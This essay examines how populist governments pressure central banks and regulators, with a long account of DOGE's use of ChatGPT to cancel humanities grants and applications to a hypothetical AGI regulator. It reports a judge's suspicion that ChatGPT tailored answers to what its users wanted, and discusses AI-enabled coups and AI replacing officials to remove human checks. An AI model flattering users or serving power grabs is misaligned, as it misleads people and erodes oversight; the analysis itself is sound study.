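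That is a modest concession, and part of it may only look like one, because a leader who expects the bank to cut rates anyway has good reason to demand the cut first and take the credit.

Binder (2024) used analysts' country reports to record political pressure on central banks. According to de Haan's (2025) review, *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, she found that about 10 percent of central banks faced reported pressure or interference in an average year, and 39 percent did at some point. Inflation was higher where there was pressure, and Binder found no clear sign that legal independence weakened this link.

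### Laws, dismissals and the leader's party

Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan looked for a more formal kind of attack, cuts to central banks' legal independence, in annual data on about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. They measured populism with the same party ratings as Gavin and Manger, and legal independence with two indexes that score the rules on appointing governors, setting policy and lending to the government. When populism rose within a country, legal independence fell by about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on the other. Their policy brief does not state how large a rise in populism these falls correspond to, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its importance.

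Populist governments in the study were no more likely than others to remove a governor before the end of the legal term. Scheurer and colleagues also found this with a measure of populism based on leaders instead of parties, although that sample was smaller. De Haan calls Turkey a clear exception. He suggests that pressure may be enough to change a central bank's policy without dismissing the governor. Dismissal also attracts attention, and can alarm investors or lead to a court challenge.

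These losses of legal independence went against a general trend. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) reports that reforms after 2016 raised central banks' legal independence in 35 cases and lowered it in only seven.

In *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, Thies (2022) found that contemporary populism is not a direct threat to central bank independence, with some evidence that left-wing populism may reduce it in law. He looked at both central bank laws and the turnover of governors, and identified populist heads of government by their ideas, as Mudde does. He argued that earlier studies had confused populism with nationalism, or with any preference for short-term benefits, a definition that could make every elected government populist.

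The left-wing exception has some support. *Fiscal Populism and Monetary Policy Rules* (Jácome, Magud and colleagues, 2026) finds, in data since 1960, that central banks lent more to the government under left-leaning populists, and that inflation rose markedly with such lending. Central bank laws usually limit lending to the government, so a leader who needs the bank to pay for his spending has a reason to change them.

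Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence*, think the type of party a leader heads matters more to central bank independence than whether he is a populist. Elites in a personalist party owe the leader their careers, so they rarely object when he attacks the central bank. Personalism and populism do not always occur together. Macky Sall of Senegal led a personalist party but was not a populist, while the Kirchners in Argentina were populists whose Peronist party was not personalist.

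Frantz and colleagues measured personalism by whether a leader had created his own party and which party posts he had held before running for national office. They compared democracies using two records of pressure on central banks, one covering 43 countries from 2010 to 2018 and Gavin and Manger's, from which they used 32 countries. Central banks faced pressure to loosen policy in about 4 percent of quarters. The estimated probability of such pressure was 1 percent under one of the least personalist parties and 4 percent under one of the most personalist. When they also accounted for party populism, personalism still had an effect, but they detected no effect of populism.

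In data on 101 democracies from 1991 to 2020, moving from a party like George W. Bush's to one like Donald Trump's lowered a central bank's legal independence by roughly 1 percent a year on average. The effect was indistinguishable from zero where parliament and the courts strongly constrained the leader.

| Study | Measure of populism | What happened to the central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin and Manger | Party rhetoric | More public pressure and lower interest rates |
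| Scheurer and colleagues | Party rhetoric, changes within a country | Weaker legal independence, no extra early dismissals |
| Thies | Heads of government with populist ideas | No general effect, perhaps weaker legal independence under the left |
| Frantz and colleagues | Party populism alongside personalism | More pressure and weaker legal independence under personalist parties, no detectable effect of populism on pressure |

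### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of attack. Thies studied laws and the turnover of governors, so a president who repeatedly insulted the governor and got the rate cut he wanted would not count as a threat in his data. Gavin and Manger counted this kind of pressure. On dismissals, Thies agrees with Scheurer and colleagues, who also found no general effect.

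The studies disagree about central bank law, and the type of comparison matters. Scheurer and colleagues found that countries with more populist politics did not have weaker central bank laws. They found a connection only when they looked at changes within a country over time. Suppose one country has long had populist parties and a strict central bank law, which it passed to join the European Union, while its neighbour has neither. Comparing the two would suggest that populism is good for central banks. If the first country then becomes more populist and weakens its law, its own history would suggest the opposite.

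It is harder to tell whether populism or personalism explains the pressure, because the two often occur together. In the test by Frantz and colleagues, the estimated effect of populism is close to zero but very imprecise, so a fairly large effect remains possible. They also rate each party's populism in the year its leader came to power, which would miss a party that became more populist in office. Their measure of personalism uses only facts from before the leader took office, so the founders of an AGI authority could check before an election whether a candidate created the party they lead.

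Populist leaders usually seem to put pressure on a central bank before they try to change the law that governs it, and early dismissals of governors seem uncommon. Leaders can influence a bank in several ways while its governor stays in office, so a governor's full term is weak evidence of the bank's independence.

### Choosing the next governor

A leader who cannot change the law or dismiss the central bank governor can wait for a vacancy and appoint an ally. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They checked whether each new governor had ties to the government, such as a recent government job, a shared ideology or a relative in the ruling party. They also read how the international press described the appointment, and asked academic economists in each country whether the governor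 had seemed independent at the time. They combined the three measures into a score between 0 and 1.

Ioannidou and colleagues found no relationship between central banks' legal independence and the independence of their governors in either developed or developing countries, though the laws are meant to produce one. Where central banks had gained the power to set monetary policy, stronger legal protection of governors was strongly associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues explain this as a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses one way of controlling the bank makes more use of another. They also found that populist governments were more likely to appoint people with political connections, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries.

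Political connections do not always make a governor obedient. Yannis Stournaras, for example, moved straight from the Greek finance ministry to the central bank in 2014. Greek authorities later prosecuted his wife, and the court acquitted her. Many observers saw the case as an attempt to make him resign, so he evidently did not obey every later government.

On average, though, economists who looked back on a governor's whole term judged those with higher scores to be more independent. Inflation was also 0.46 percentage points lower under governors who scored one standard deviation higher. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that causation could run the other way, since a government with high inflation or heavy debts may be more tempted to appoint an ally.

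Two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and one at Stockholm University studied what happens after such appointments. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) covers 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. The economists first set aside changes that followed clear rules and showed no sign of political friction or favour. All three then read news reports on the remaining cases to judge the motive. Most of the 11 advanced economies had no politically motivated changes. In four emerging markets, at least three-quarters of changes were politically motivated.

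After a political change, short-term interest rates fell and both growth and inflation rose. Long-term inflation expectations did not change if the new governor was orthodox. If he held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate with the finance ministry, they rose over two years by 1 percentage point more than in a comparison group. A leader may therefore gain most from a loyal governor whom investors consider orthodox.

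The study does not measure populism. One of its examples of political changes is from the presidency of Mauricio Macri, a conventional centre-right president of Argentina. Another is from 2023, when Javier Milei, who had promised to close the central bank, won the Argentine presidency and picked an ally of his future economy minister to run the bank.

An insulated AGI authority could have the same problem as the central banks in Ioannidou and colleagues' study. A president would have little reason to care who led the authority if its head only advised him. If the head alone could grant or refuse licences, and he could not dismiss her for seven years, he would have a strong reason to choose someone loyal when the post fell vacant. In the study, governments were less inclined to appoint allies while their countries were joining the EU or receiving IMF support, probably because outsiders could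 withhold membership or support. Without such outside pressure, the authority's founder could let scientific academies draw up a shortlist or require the opposition's consent, but a determined president might leave the post vacant until he got the candidate he wanted.

### Whom regulators meet

Research on other regulators is much thinner. *There are no independent regulators under populist rule*, by Rafael Labanino and Michael Dobbins, examines access to these regulators, which outsiders can observe more easily than motives. In 2019 and 2020, Labanino and Dobbins surveyed more than 400 interest groups working on energy, healthcare and higher education in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. Populists governed the first three countries at the time. The Slovenian fieldwork took place before the populist Janez Janša returned to power.

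Groups in the survey reported how often they had met regulatory agencies over 12 months. In the three populist countries, groups with good access to the governing parties and parliament typically met regulators about once a month, while excluded groups rarely met them more than once a year. In Slovenia, groups met regulators about twice a year whether or not they had political connections.

The Czech result matters most for the theory of technopopulism. Andrej Babiš promised government by experts, and Czech democracy had declined only slightly, compared with a steep decline in Hungary. Yet political connections mattered at least as much for access to regulators in the Czech Republic as in Poland. Babiš's respect for expertise apparently did not make Czech regulators more open to outside specialists.

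This evidence cannot fully prove the claim in the article's title. Slovenia is the only comparison, and it may have differed from the other three countries before any populist took office. Labanino and Dobbins did not follow the same groups through a change of government. Excluded groups might also ask for fewer meetings because they expect refusals. Still, the gap between monthly and yearly meetings is large, and it appeared without any need to close an agency or change its powers.

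Unequal access could determine what the staff of an AGI authority know. Suppose the authority is writing a rule on how quickly companies must report dangerous behaviour by their systems. It meets the president's favourite company every month, but meets that company's smaller competitors, hospital associations and academic critics only once a year. Honest, skilled staff might still write a rule that suits the favoured company, because only its engineers have explained what is practical. A public register of meetings would reveal this pattern if officials kept it honestly.

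### When populists keep their economists

Populists in Latin America have long worked with economic experts. *Populists and Technocrats in Latin America* (Barrenechea and Dargent, 2020) studies nine South American presidents who came to power from the late 1980s onwards and distinguishes three kinds of relationship between presidents and experts. In cooperation, experts have real power over economic policy. In cohabitation, the president gives them no new power but leaves them in office and respects the finance ministry's budget limits. In conflict, the president removes the experts, decides economic policy himself and appoints loyalists with little experience.

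The outcome depends partly on the populist's mandate. Right-wing populists in the region tended to win during security crises or after severe economic mismanagement, and they relied on business elites, foreign investors and international lenders. A respected economist in the finance ministry reassured these supporters. Left-wing populists won by promising to redistribute income quickly, which requires spending that such economists often oppose.

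The other condition is the international economy. When prices for the country's exports are low, a left-wing populist in government has little money to spend and tolerates experts because he needs them to manage the shortage. When prices rise, he can dismiss them.

Barrenechea and Dargent studied 11 cases, splitting some presidencies in two when economic conditions changed. Right-wing populists such as Álvaro Uribe in Colombia cooperated with economic experts. Uribe kept up a five-decade tradition of appointing them to the finance ministry, although he was popular enough to break it with little political damage. Lucio Gutiérrez in Ecuador, a left-wing populist short of money, cohabited with them. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Néstor Kirchner in Argentina came into conflict with them after a commodity boom began. Ten of the 11 cases fit the prediction. The exception was Evo Morales in Bolivia,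 who governed in good economic times and was expected to come into conflict with the experts.

Guasti and Buštíková summarise the result by saying that cohabitation is more common than conflict. The original claim is slightly weaker, since it says only that cohabitation is more common than people expect. Both claims contradict the idea that populists will drive out experts whenever they can. But Barrenechea and Dargent chose and classified the cases themselves, and the evidence concerns only finance ministers and their staff. A president can usually dismiss these officials, and may tolerate them because they cannot defy him for long.

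They also left out President Rafael Correa of Ecuador because he claimed to be an expert himself, so they could not separate the populist from the technocrat. Frantz and colleagues list him among leaders whose personalist parties helped them gain more control over the central bank, in his case through a 2008 law. His case fits the suspicion that a leader who claims expertise may see an independent agency as a rival.

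Applying the two conditions to AI requires some guesswork. A leader whose supporters include foreign investors and companies that sell AI systems abroad might keep a respected authority to reassure them. A leader who had promised voters quick benefits from AI, such as cheap medical advice or a national AI company, would be more likely to resent the delays it caused. He might tolerate the authority while his country depended on foreign chips or loans, and turn against it when money was plentiful. That would be a bad time to lose it, because companies would also have the most money for large training runs.

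### Undoing capture and closure

Capture can outlast the government that carried it out. Poland's nationalist Law and Justice party lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and Donald Tusk formed a new government that December. Adam Glapiński, an old ally of the party's leader, was still governor of the central bank, and his six-year term ran until 2028. In March 2024, members of Tusk's coalition began proceedings to bring him before the State Tribunal, a special court for senior officials, but opening the proceedings did not remove him from office.

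Tusk's coalition also lacked the three-fifths majority it needed to override presidential vetoes. President Andrzej Duda came from Law and Justice, and the party backed Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025. The government therefore had trouble passing laws to repair institutions.

It moved much faster on state broadcasting. In December 2023 the culture minister dismissed the managers of public television and radio under ordinary company law, bypassing a council that the previous government had set up to make such appointments. Law and Justice accused him of breaking the law, and some legal experts who disliked the old management also had doubts about his methods. A new government that respects every term of office and procedure leaves its predecessor's people in charge, but if it finds a way round them, a later populist can use the same method.

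In Hungary, the main legal obstacle to repairs is that Orbán's party wrote many rules, including those on the central bank, into "cardinal" laws, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. A new government with that majority could rewrite these laws within months. Appointments also slow repairs. In March 2025 Orbán's finance minister, Mihály Varga, became governor of the central bank for six years, so his term ends after that of the parliament elected in April 2026.

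If a populist government closes an agency instead of capturing it, the next government has no hostile board to wait out. But it has to pass a law to create a new agency, or in Mexico a constitutional amendment, and then hire new staff. A captured agency still has a building, records and powers, and perhaps some competent people who kept quiet.

Whether it would be better to repair a captured AGI authority or rebuild it would depend on how long the capture had lasted. After two years, a new head might find most of the testing laboratory intact and restore honest licensing quickly, if the law let her take office. After ten years, the laboratory might employ only loyalists with secure jobs, and she might do better to close it and start again.

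### Who would punish an attack on an AI regulator?

Gavin and Manger found that financial markets can dissuade populists from attacking a central bank. An AGI authority would lack this protection. Markets respond even to the choice of a central bank governor. In Ioannidou and colleagues' data, government bonds returned 0.12 percent more over 11 days when the new governor was one standard deviation more independent. The difference is small, but the government sees the market reaction almost at once.

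A bad market reaction does not always stop a determined leader. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president, wanted low interest rates and replaced central bank governors who resisted. Murat Uysal served from July 2019 to November 2020, and his successor, Naci Ağbal, only until March 2021. The business school IESE reports that inflation rose from 10 percent in 2019 to 85 percent in 2022. Erdoğan still won re-election in 2023.

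How a central bank responds to political pressure also depends on the country's other institutions. The International Economic Association's *Silence is golden* describes a comparison of the Turkish and American central banks, which found that only the Turkish bank departed from its usual behaviour when both faced strong political pressure to cut rates. Pressure on the American bank has since grown. According to The Economist's *Central bank independence at risk*, Trump spent a year bullying the Federal Reserve to cut rates faster, and in January 2026 its chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had taken legal action against the bank.

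Investors might even welcome an attack on an AI regulator. If a president dismissed the head of an AGI authority for refusing a company a licence, that company's shares would probably rise. Investors would expect earlier sales, while the harm from any accident would fall mostly on other people, perhaps years later. Competitors might suffer if the new head favoured that company, but they would have reason to keep quiet because they would need the new head's approval for their own systems.

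Foreign regulators might come closest to filling the gap. Aircraft makers, for example, need other countries to trust their home regulator's certificates. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did. If other countries accepted an AGI authority's tests in the same way, the home country's AI companies could lose their foreign customers if the authority were captured, so they would have a reason to defend it. This would work less well for a system that a government used only in its own army or security services, or for a country whose AI was so good that others bought it regardless.

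Insurers could add some pressure by charging more to cover systems whose tests they no longer trusted, but they would need data on enough past accidents to estimate the risk, and they might refuse to cover a catastrophe at any price. Scientists who resigned publicly would also warn the public, but voters could not easily tell whether the scientists had found a real danger or disliked the president.

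Outside tests could make some of these signals clearer. If a foreign institute and a university laboratory regularly tested the same systems as the authority, a growing gap between their results and the authority's would be hard to explain away. The authority would have to give them access to the systems, preferably under a law that a new head could not cancel.

Populists may leave central bank governors in office partly because dismissing them frightens investors. The same leaders might openly dismiss the head of an AGI authority, or close it, because few people would lose money immediately. The record of central banks therefore probably understates how often populists would dismiss the head of an AI regulator or close the agency.

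## DOGE and whether AI can replace officials and experts

A populist leader who takes over an agency still needs people to do its work, and those people can refuse, delay or talk to journalists. Brazilian officials slowed Jair Bolsonaro's government this way for a while. An AGI authority would be hard to misuse if its scientists refused to sign false test reports. If AI systems could do the work of scientists and officials, a leader would no longer have to persuade or frighten people into doing it, or find others who would.

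The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran for Donald Trump in the first months of 2025, offers some evidence on whether AI has begun to replace officials and experts. Its staff used AI to help decide which grants, contracts and rules the American government should end, but much of what DOGE did needed no AI.

### From software to spending cuts

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025. Despite its name, it was not a department, which only Congress can create. Kalema explains in a Harvard Kennedy School blog post that the order's stated purpose was to modernise federal software and help agencies' computer systems work together. The order renamed the US Digital Service, which gave agencies technical help, and added a temporary organisation that would end on 4 July 2026. Each agency had to form a DOGE team, typically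 with a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer.

The teams' work soon went beyond software. On 26 February a second order gave agency heads 30 days to work with the DOGE team leaders on reviewing the agencies' contracts and grants, and on ending or changing some of them to save money and advance Trump's policies.

Musk's temporary status let him work for the government for 130 days. He left in May 2025 when those days ran out, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* (2026). By November the head of the federal personnel office was saying that DOGE "doesn't exist", although he later added that its principles were "alive and well". DOGE formally ended on the planned date. Some of its staff still work in federal agencies, according to CNN's *DOGE claims of saving $110 billion are incorrect and unreliable, watchdog says* (2026). The White House budget director,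 Russ Vought, told Congress that there would be no final report.

Musk's businesses gave him personal reasons to weaken certain agencies. Early in 2025, Stanger pointed out in *Efficiency − or empire?* that the road safety regulator had repeatedly investigated his car company, Tesla, that the financial regulator had penalised him for posts that moved markets, and that environmental rules constrained his rocket company, SpaceX. She feared that he would cut these agencies' powers or feed government data into his company xAI's AI system. She did not show that he had done either, but he had a conflict of interest either way, because his staff could review the jobs and spending of the agencies that regulated him.

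### A question for ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) gives federal grants to scholars, museums and archives. In the first days of April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, later obtained the emails, spreadsheets and testimony behind the decision, and her ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) describes each step.

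Normally, panels of specialists review every application. Agency staff and a council of private citizens then make recommendations, and the chair decides. Chairs accepted the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time and almost never ended a grant after awarding it. An official with about two decades at the agency could remember only a couple of terminations, and in those the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

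On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or managed grants. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated how closely each grant from the Biden years related to DEI and a few similar subjects. Fox wanted to end more grants than this review suggested, so he turned to those the staff had marked as unrelated.

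Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, in less than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Such a broad question produced some strange answers. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It said that a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps would contribute to "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had tailored its answers to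 what the two men wanted to hear. That is possible, but the words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain the results.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the finished lists. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons, and he later testified that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. Fox then sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency's official system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

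McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, the government argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that she ordered the agency to restore the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere.

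ChatGPT probably changed the outcome very little. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, such as projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". Before meeting the agency's leaders, Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the grants into lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The AI mainly supplied a quick reason for each decision, and the letters to recipients did not use those reasons. The letters said the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda.

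### Contracts and regulations

DOGE also used AI to review contracts. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described a program that DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia had written for the Department of Veterans Affairs. It used a language model to classify contracts as "munchable" if the department could do without them, based on roughly the first 10,000 characters of each. The model often got contract values wrong. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, and Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply act on his code's output.

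Staff at the veterans' department could reject a bad suggestion, a safeguard that the humanities agency lacked. How well this worked depended on whether they had the time and knowledge to read the rest of the contract and felt free to disagree with DOGE.

A more ambitious program, the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", was meant to help repeal about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* criticises the administration's plan to undo regulations with "barely any human oversight". After choosing a rule to repeal, an agency normally has to publish its proposal, answer public comments and explain its decision well enough to satisfy a court. AI can help draft the answers and the explanation, but someone in the agency still has to defend them.

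The humanities case also shows that using AI can leave evidence against the government. At first the government gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs could read the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. Officials who discussed the same grants in a meeting might have left much less evidence.

### What DOGE did without AI

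Dismissals and resignations changed the government far more than these programs did. More than 260,000 federal employees left in 2025, according to People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down* (2026). The administration used layoffs, early retirement, a deferred resignation scheme and a hiring freeze, none of which requires AI. DOGE also helped dismantle the foreign aid agency, USAID.

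Inspectors general, who look for fraud, waste and abuse inside federal agencies, might have investigated all this. Mansfield reports in *More than a year after Elon Musk's departure, DOGE formally shuts down* that Trump fired many of them and that a court let the dismissals stand.

Control of computer systems gave DOGE another kind of power. Stanger cites reports that its staff could see the government's payment system, including people's bank details and tax documents, and could change its software. Someone who controls payments can cut off a programme's funding without persuading the officials who run it.

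DOGE's allies also wanted to combine government databases. *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who became a senior technology official, said the government needed "a centralized data repository". At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, unions and retirees sued to keep DOGE away from medical histories and bank details. A judge blocked its access in March 2025, finding that the government had not explained why a few employees needed to see almost everything. On 6 June the Supreme Court voted six to three to restore DOGE's access while the case continued. A central database would be much more useful to a leader with good AI than to one without it, because no human staff could read all those records.

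People Matters reports that agencies advertised more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, and that some took employees back after finding that the cuts had affected critical operations. This suggests that AI had not made large numbers of officials unnecessary by then, since agencies would have had little reason to recruit if it had taken over the work of the people who left. Many of the advertisements must reflect ordinary turnover, so they don't measure how many dismissals were mistakes.

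### The savings

Musk promised to cut federal spending by $2 trillion. DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion in savings on its website. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *DOGE's Wall of Receipts Doesn't Add Up* (2026), $110 billion of the claimed savings came from contracts, grants and leases, and the rest from things such as job cuts and repealed regulations.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the $110 billion in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) and found that some of the claimed savings were wrong and others lacked evidence. Two Democratic senators who had requested the audit gave more of its figures in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. Journalists also checked some of the largest items, including in CBS News' *DOGE's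 "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims* (2026).

| DOGE's claim | What others found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It identified 264 leases to end | 108 were already ending before DOGE existed | GAO |
| It saved $27.4 billion on 2,503 contracts | No agency had acted to end them | Senate committee |
| It saved $1.7 billion on a single Defense Department computing contract | Nobody ended the contract | CBS News |
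| It saved billions on grants | DOGE gave too little information to check its method for 96 percent of these savings | GAO |
| It made three of its largest cuts by August 2025 | They saved less than 3 percent of what DOGE said | CBS News |

These claims may overlap, so their sums should not be added. DOGE corrected some errors. Washington Technology's *GAO to DOGE* (2026) reports that DOGE once listed 679 leases with savings of $400 million, then removed 415 and lowered the figure to $53.5 million. But DOGE left out the cost of ending leases and contracts early, and it did not answer the auditors' questions. USA Today found that agencies had already fully paid for 30 percent of the contracts that DOGE ended, so ending them saved almost nothing.

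The government may still have saved a lot of money, since 260,000 people left its payroll. But nobody outside DOGE has been able to confirm a total, and the published audits and reviews do not show how much of any savings came from AI.

### Officials who answer only to the top

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes a common picture of bureaucracy in which a leader gives an order and each layer of officials distorts it on the way down. AI looks like the solution to people who accept this picture, because it would carry out the order exactly.

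Their clearest example is Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball wrote in 2025 that managers would soon be able to give orders to millions of AI agents, which would all obey without question. He noted that Republicans were promoting the unitary executive theory at the time, and that AI might make a unitary executive more achievable than anyone had imagined. Farrell and Shalizi also mention a conversation shortly after Trump's election with someone close to DOGE. Asked whether firing expert employees might endanger national security, the person said it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of their jobs anyway.

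One conversation cannot show why Trump and Musk acted as they did. Farrell and Shalizi accept that DOGE had many causes. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell (2026) doubts that Vought, who also wanted to shrink the bureaucracy, ever read this kind of AI theory. Cavanaugh's testimony in the humanities case is better evidence of the motive. He said DOGE tried to act quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations".

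Farrell distinguishes DOGE from other reformers who also complain about slow government. Those reformers want to free officials from excessive rules so that officials can use their own judgment and respond better to the public, whereas DOGE wanted officials to respond to the people at the top. The other reformers would use software to help a benefits officer decide cases sooner, while DOGE's supporters might use the same software to decide cases without the officer.

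Farrell and Shalizi think that people who hope to replace officials misunderstand their work. Officials do more than carry out a finished plan, because plans contain conflicting goals. In the 1930s, an American agency that created public jobs had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation could determine how much of one goal to give up for the other. Officials at every level make such choices and adjust to one another's decisions, often without orders from above.

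They also expect officials to learn to manipulate the AI systems that assess them. Chinese leaders used economic growth figures to judge provincial officials, who responded by distorting the figures. If leaders rely on AI summaries instead, officials can fill the underlying documents with material that will make the summaries flattering. Similarly, the head of an AGI authority might receive excellent reports on inspections that found no problems only because the inspectors had stopped looking for them.

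These are good reasons to doubt that AI will make government run smoothly, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will make government more obedient. A leader who cares mostly about control may accept poor trade-offs from the AI as long as they are the ones he wants. Farrell and Shalizi also argue that current models are unreliable at long chains of reasoning and that larger models won't easily solve this. That argument could become outdated as the technology changes, whereas the argument about conflicting goals would apply to any model.

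### The case for DOGE, and for the tools without it

DOGE's defenders say it carried out what voters had chosen. NewsOne's *Elon Musk's Ill-Fated DOGE Endeavor Officially Over* quotes a White House spokesman saying that Trump had "a clear mandate" to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. On this view, a president is not really in charge if officials can keep a grant going by delaying. Modernisers also complained, reasonably, that agencies keep incompatible records and that staff spend time on work that software could help with.

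An election gave Trump control of the executive branch, but Congress had decided how the humanities agency should make grants. DOGE was also hard to hold accountable. It published its savings, which made it more open than many cost-cutting programmes, but it did not cooperate with the auditors. It also hid the use of ChatGPT from the agency's head, who supposedly signed the letters, so voters could not judge its methods.

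The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a position between these two. In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government*, Schneier (2025) argues that DOGE's version of AI had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, and had produced few savings or working automations. He thinks a different government could use the same technology well. AI could do a first review of documents for disability benefits, which about 30,000 Americans a year die waiting for. It could also translate government services or help immigration judges with their backlog.

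In his view, even the deregulation program could have an honest use. Ireland had people revise its old laws without a partisan aim, and AI could help find obsolete or duplicate rules elsewhere. But in the United States, the program's supporters openly wanted fewer regulations, so he did not expect its analysis to be neutral. He would require agencies to disclose each use of AI, as Canada does, and have independent inspectors enforce the rules.

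Schneier's argument is convincing about the technology but harder to apply to a populist government, because the inspectors he relies on are among the officials Trump dismissed. If a careful government builds a joined database to pay disability benefits sooner, its successor can use it to find and punish opponents. Anyone building such a system needs to ask how it would work without inspectors.

### Power without cooperation

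Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has had to rely on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, and warned that advanced AI could replace both. Bullock and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Farrell and Shalizi criticise, imagine a single vast system that does all of a bureaucracy's work. They expect it to strengthen hierarchies, and accept that it could also reduce individual freedom and make the state harder to understand.

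Some of this is easier to observe in surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that AI greatly reduces the labour that mass surveillance needs, and that rules requiring a human to check the results often had little effect because users did not follow them. They call this kind of protection a "symbolic safeguard". Their study does not cover DOGE, but McDonald's typed signature fits the description.

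DOGE supports part of the argument. Two men without relevant experience ended over 1,400 grants within three weeks of their first meeting, against the advice of the agency's acting head. Reading that many applications properly would have taken specialists months. The two men used ChatGPT to skip this work and still have a written reason for each case.

They still depended on other people. NEH staff had compiled the spreadsheet with the descriptions and made the first ratings, and McDonald complained but let them use his name. Their real advantage was the president's backing, which Fox used to press McDonald. Fox wrote that "we're getting pressure from the top", although Cavanaugh later testified that they had received none. But they did not have the courts' cooperation, and Judge McMahon froze the terminations in 2025 and overturned them the following year.

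Ending a programme also takes much less skill than running one. DOGE used AI to choose what to stop, and stopping the wrong thing still saves money. Choosing which scholars deserve next year's grants would require the knowledge that Fox and Cavanaugh did not use. DOGE's record is therefore little evidence of whether AI can replace competent officials, and somewhat better evidence of whether it can help a leader override them.

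The tools were also primitive by the standards of late 2026. A current AI model could read every application in full, along with the law that governs the agency, and write a sensible page about each grant with fewer absurd mistakes. But it would not have given DOGE the authority to end the grants or made the policy neutral between viewpoints. It might have made the problem harder to see. McMahon could tell that something was wrong partly because the reasons were ridiculous, and with 1,400 well-written justifications she would have taken much longer to recognize the problem. Peterson's model, in which a government revises its justifications until they pass review, fits this possibility better than what DOGE did.

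At an AGI authority, a leader could exploit the wording of the questions put to an AI system. Suppose the president's aides have dismissed half the testing laboratory's staff and use an AI system to review the remaining evidence on new models. For a company they dislike, they ask whether the evidence relates at all to a possible danger. For a friendly company, they ask whether it proves a danger beyond doubt. The AI might answer both questions correctly, yet the first company would lose its licence and the second would get one. An experienced scientist who saw both questions would notice the difference at once.

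The president would still need people to gather the evidence, enter data centres and defend the decisions in court, but he would need fewer of them and could choose them for loyalty. He would also depend on the AI's supplier, which might be a company the authority regulates.

### Whether DOGE was technopopulist

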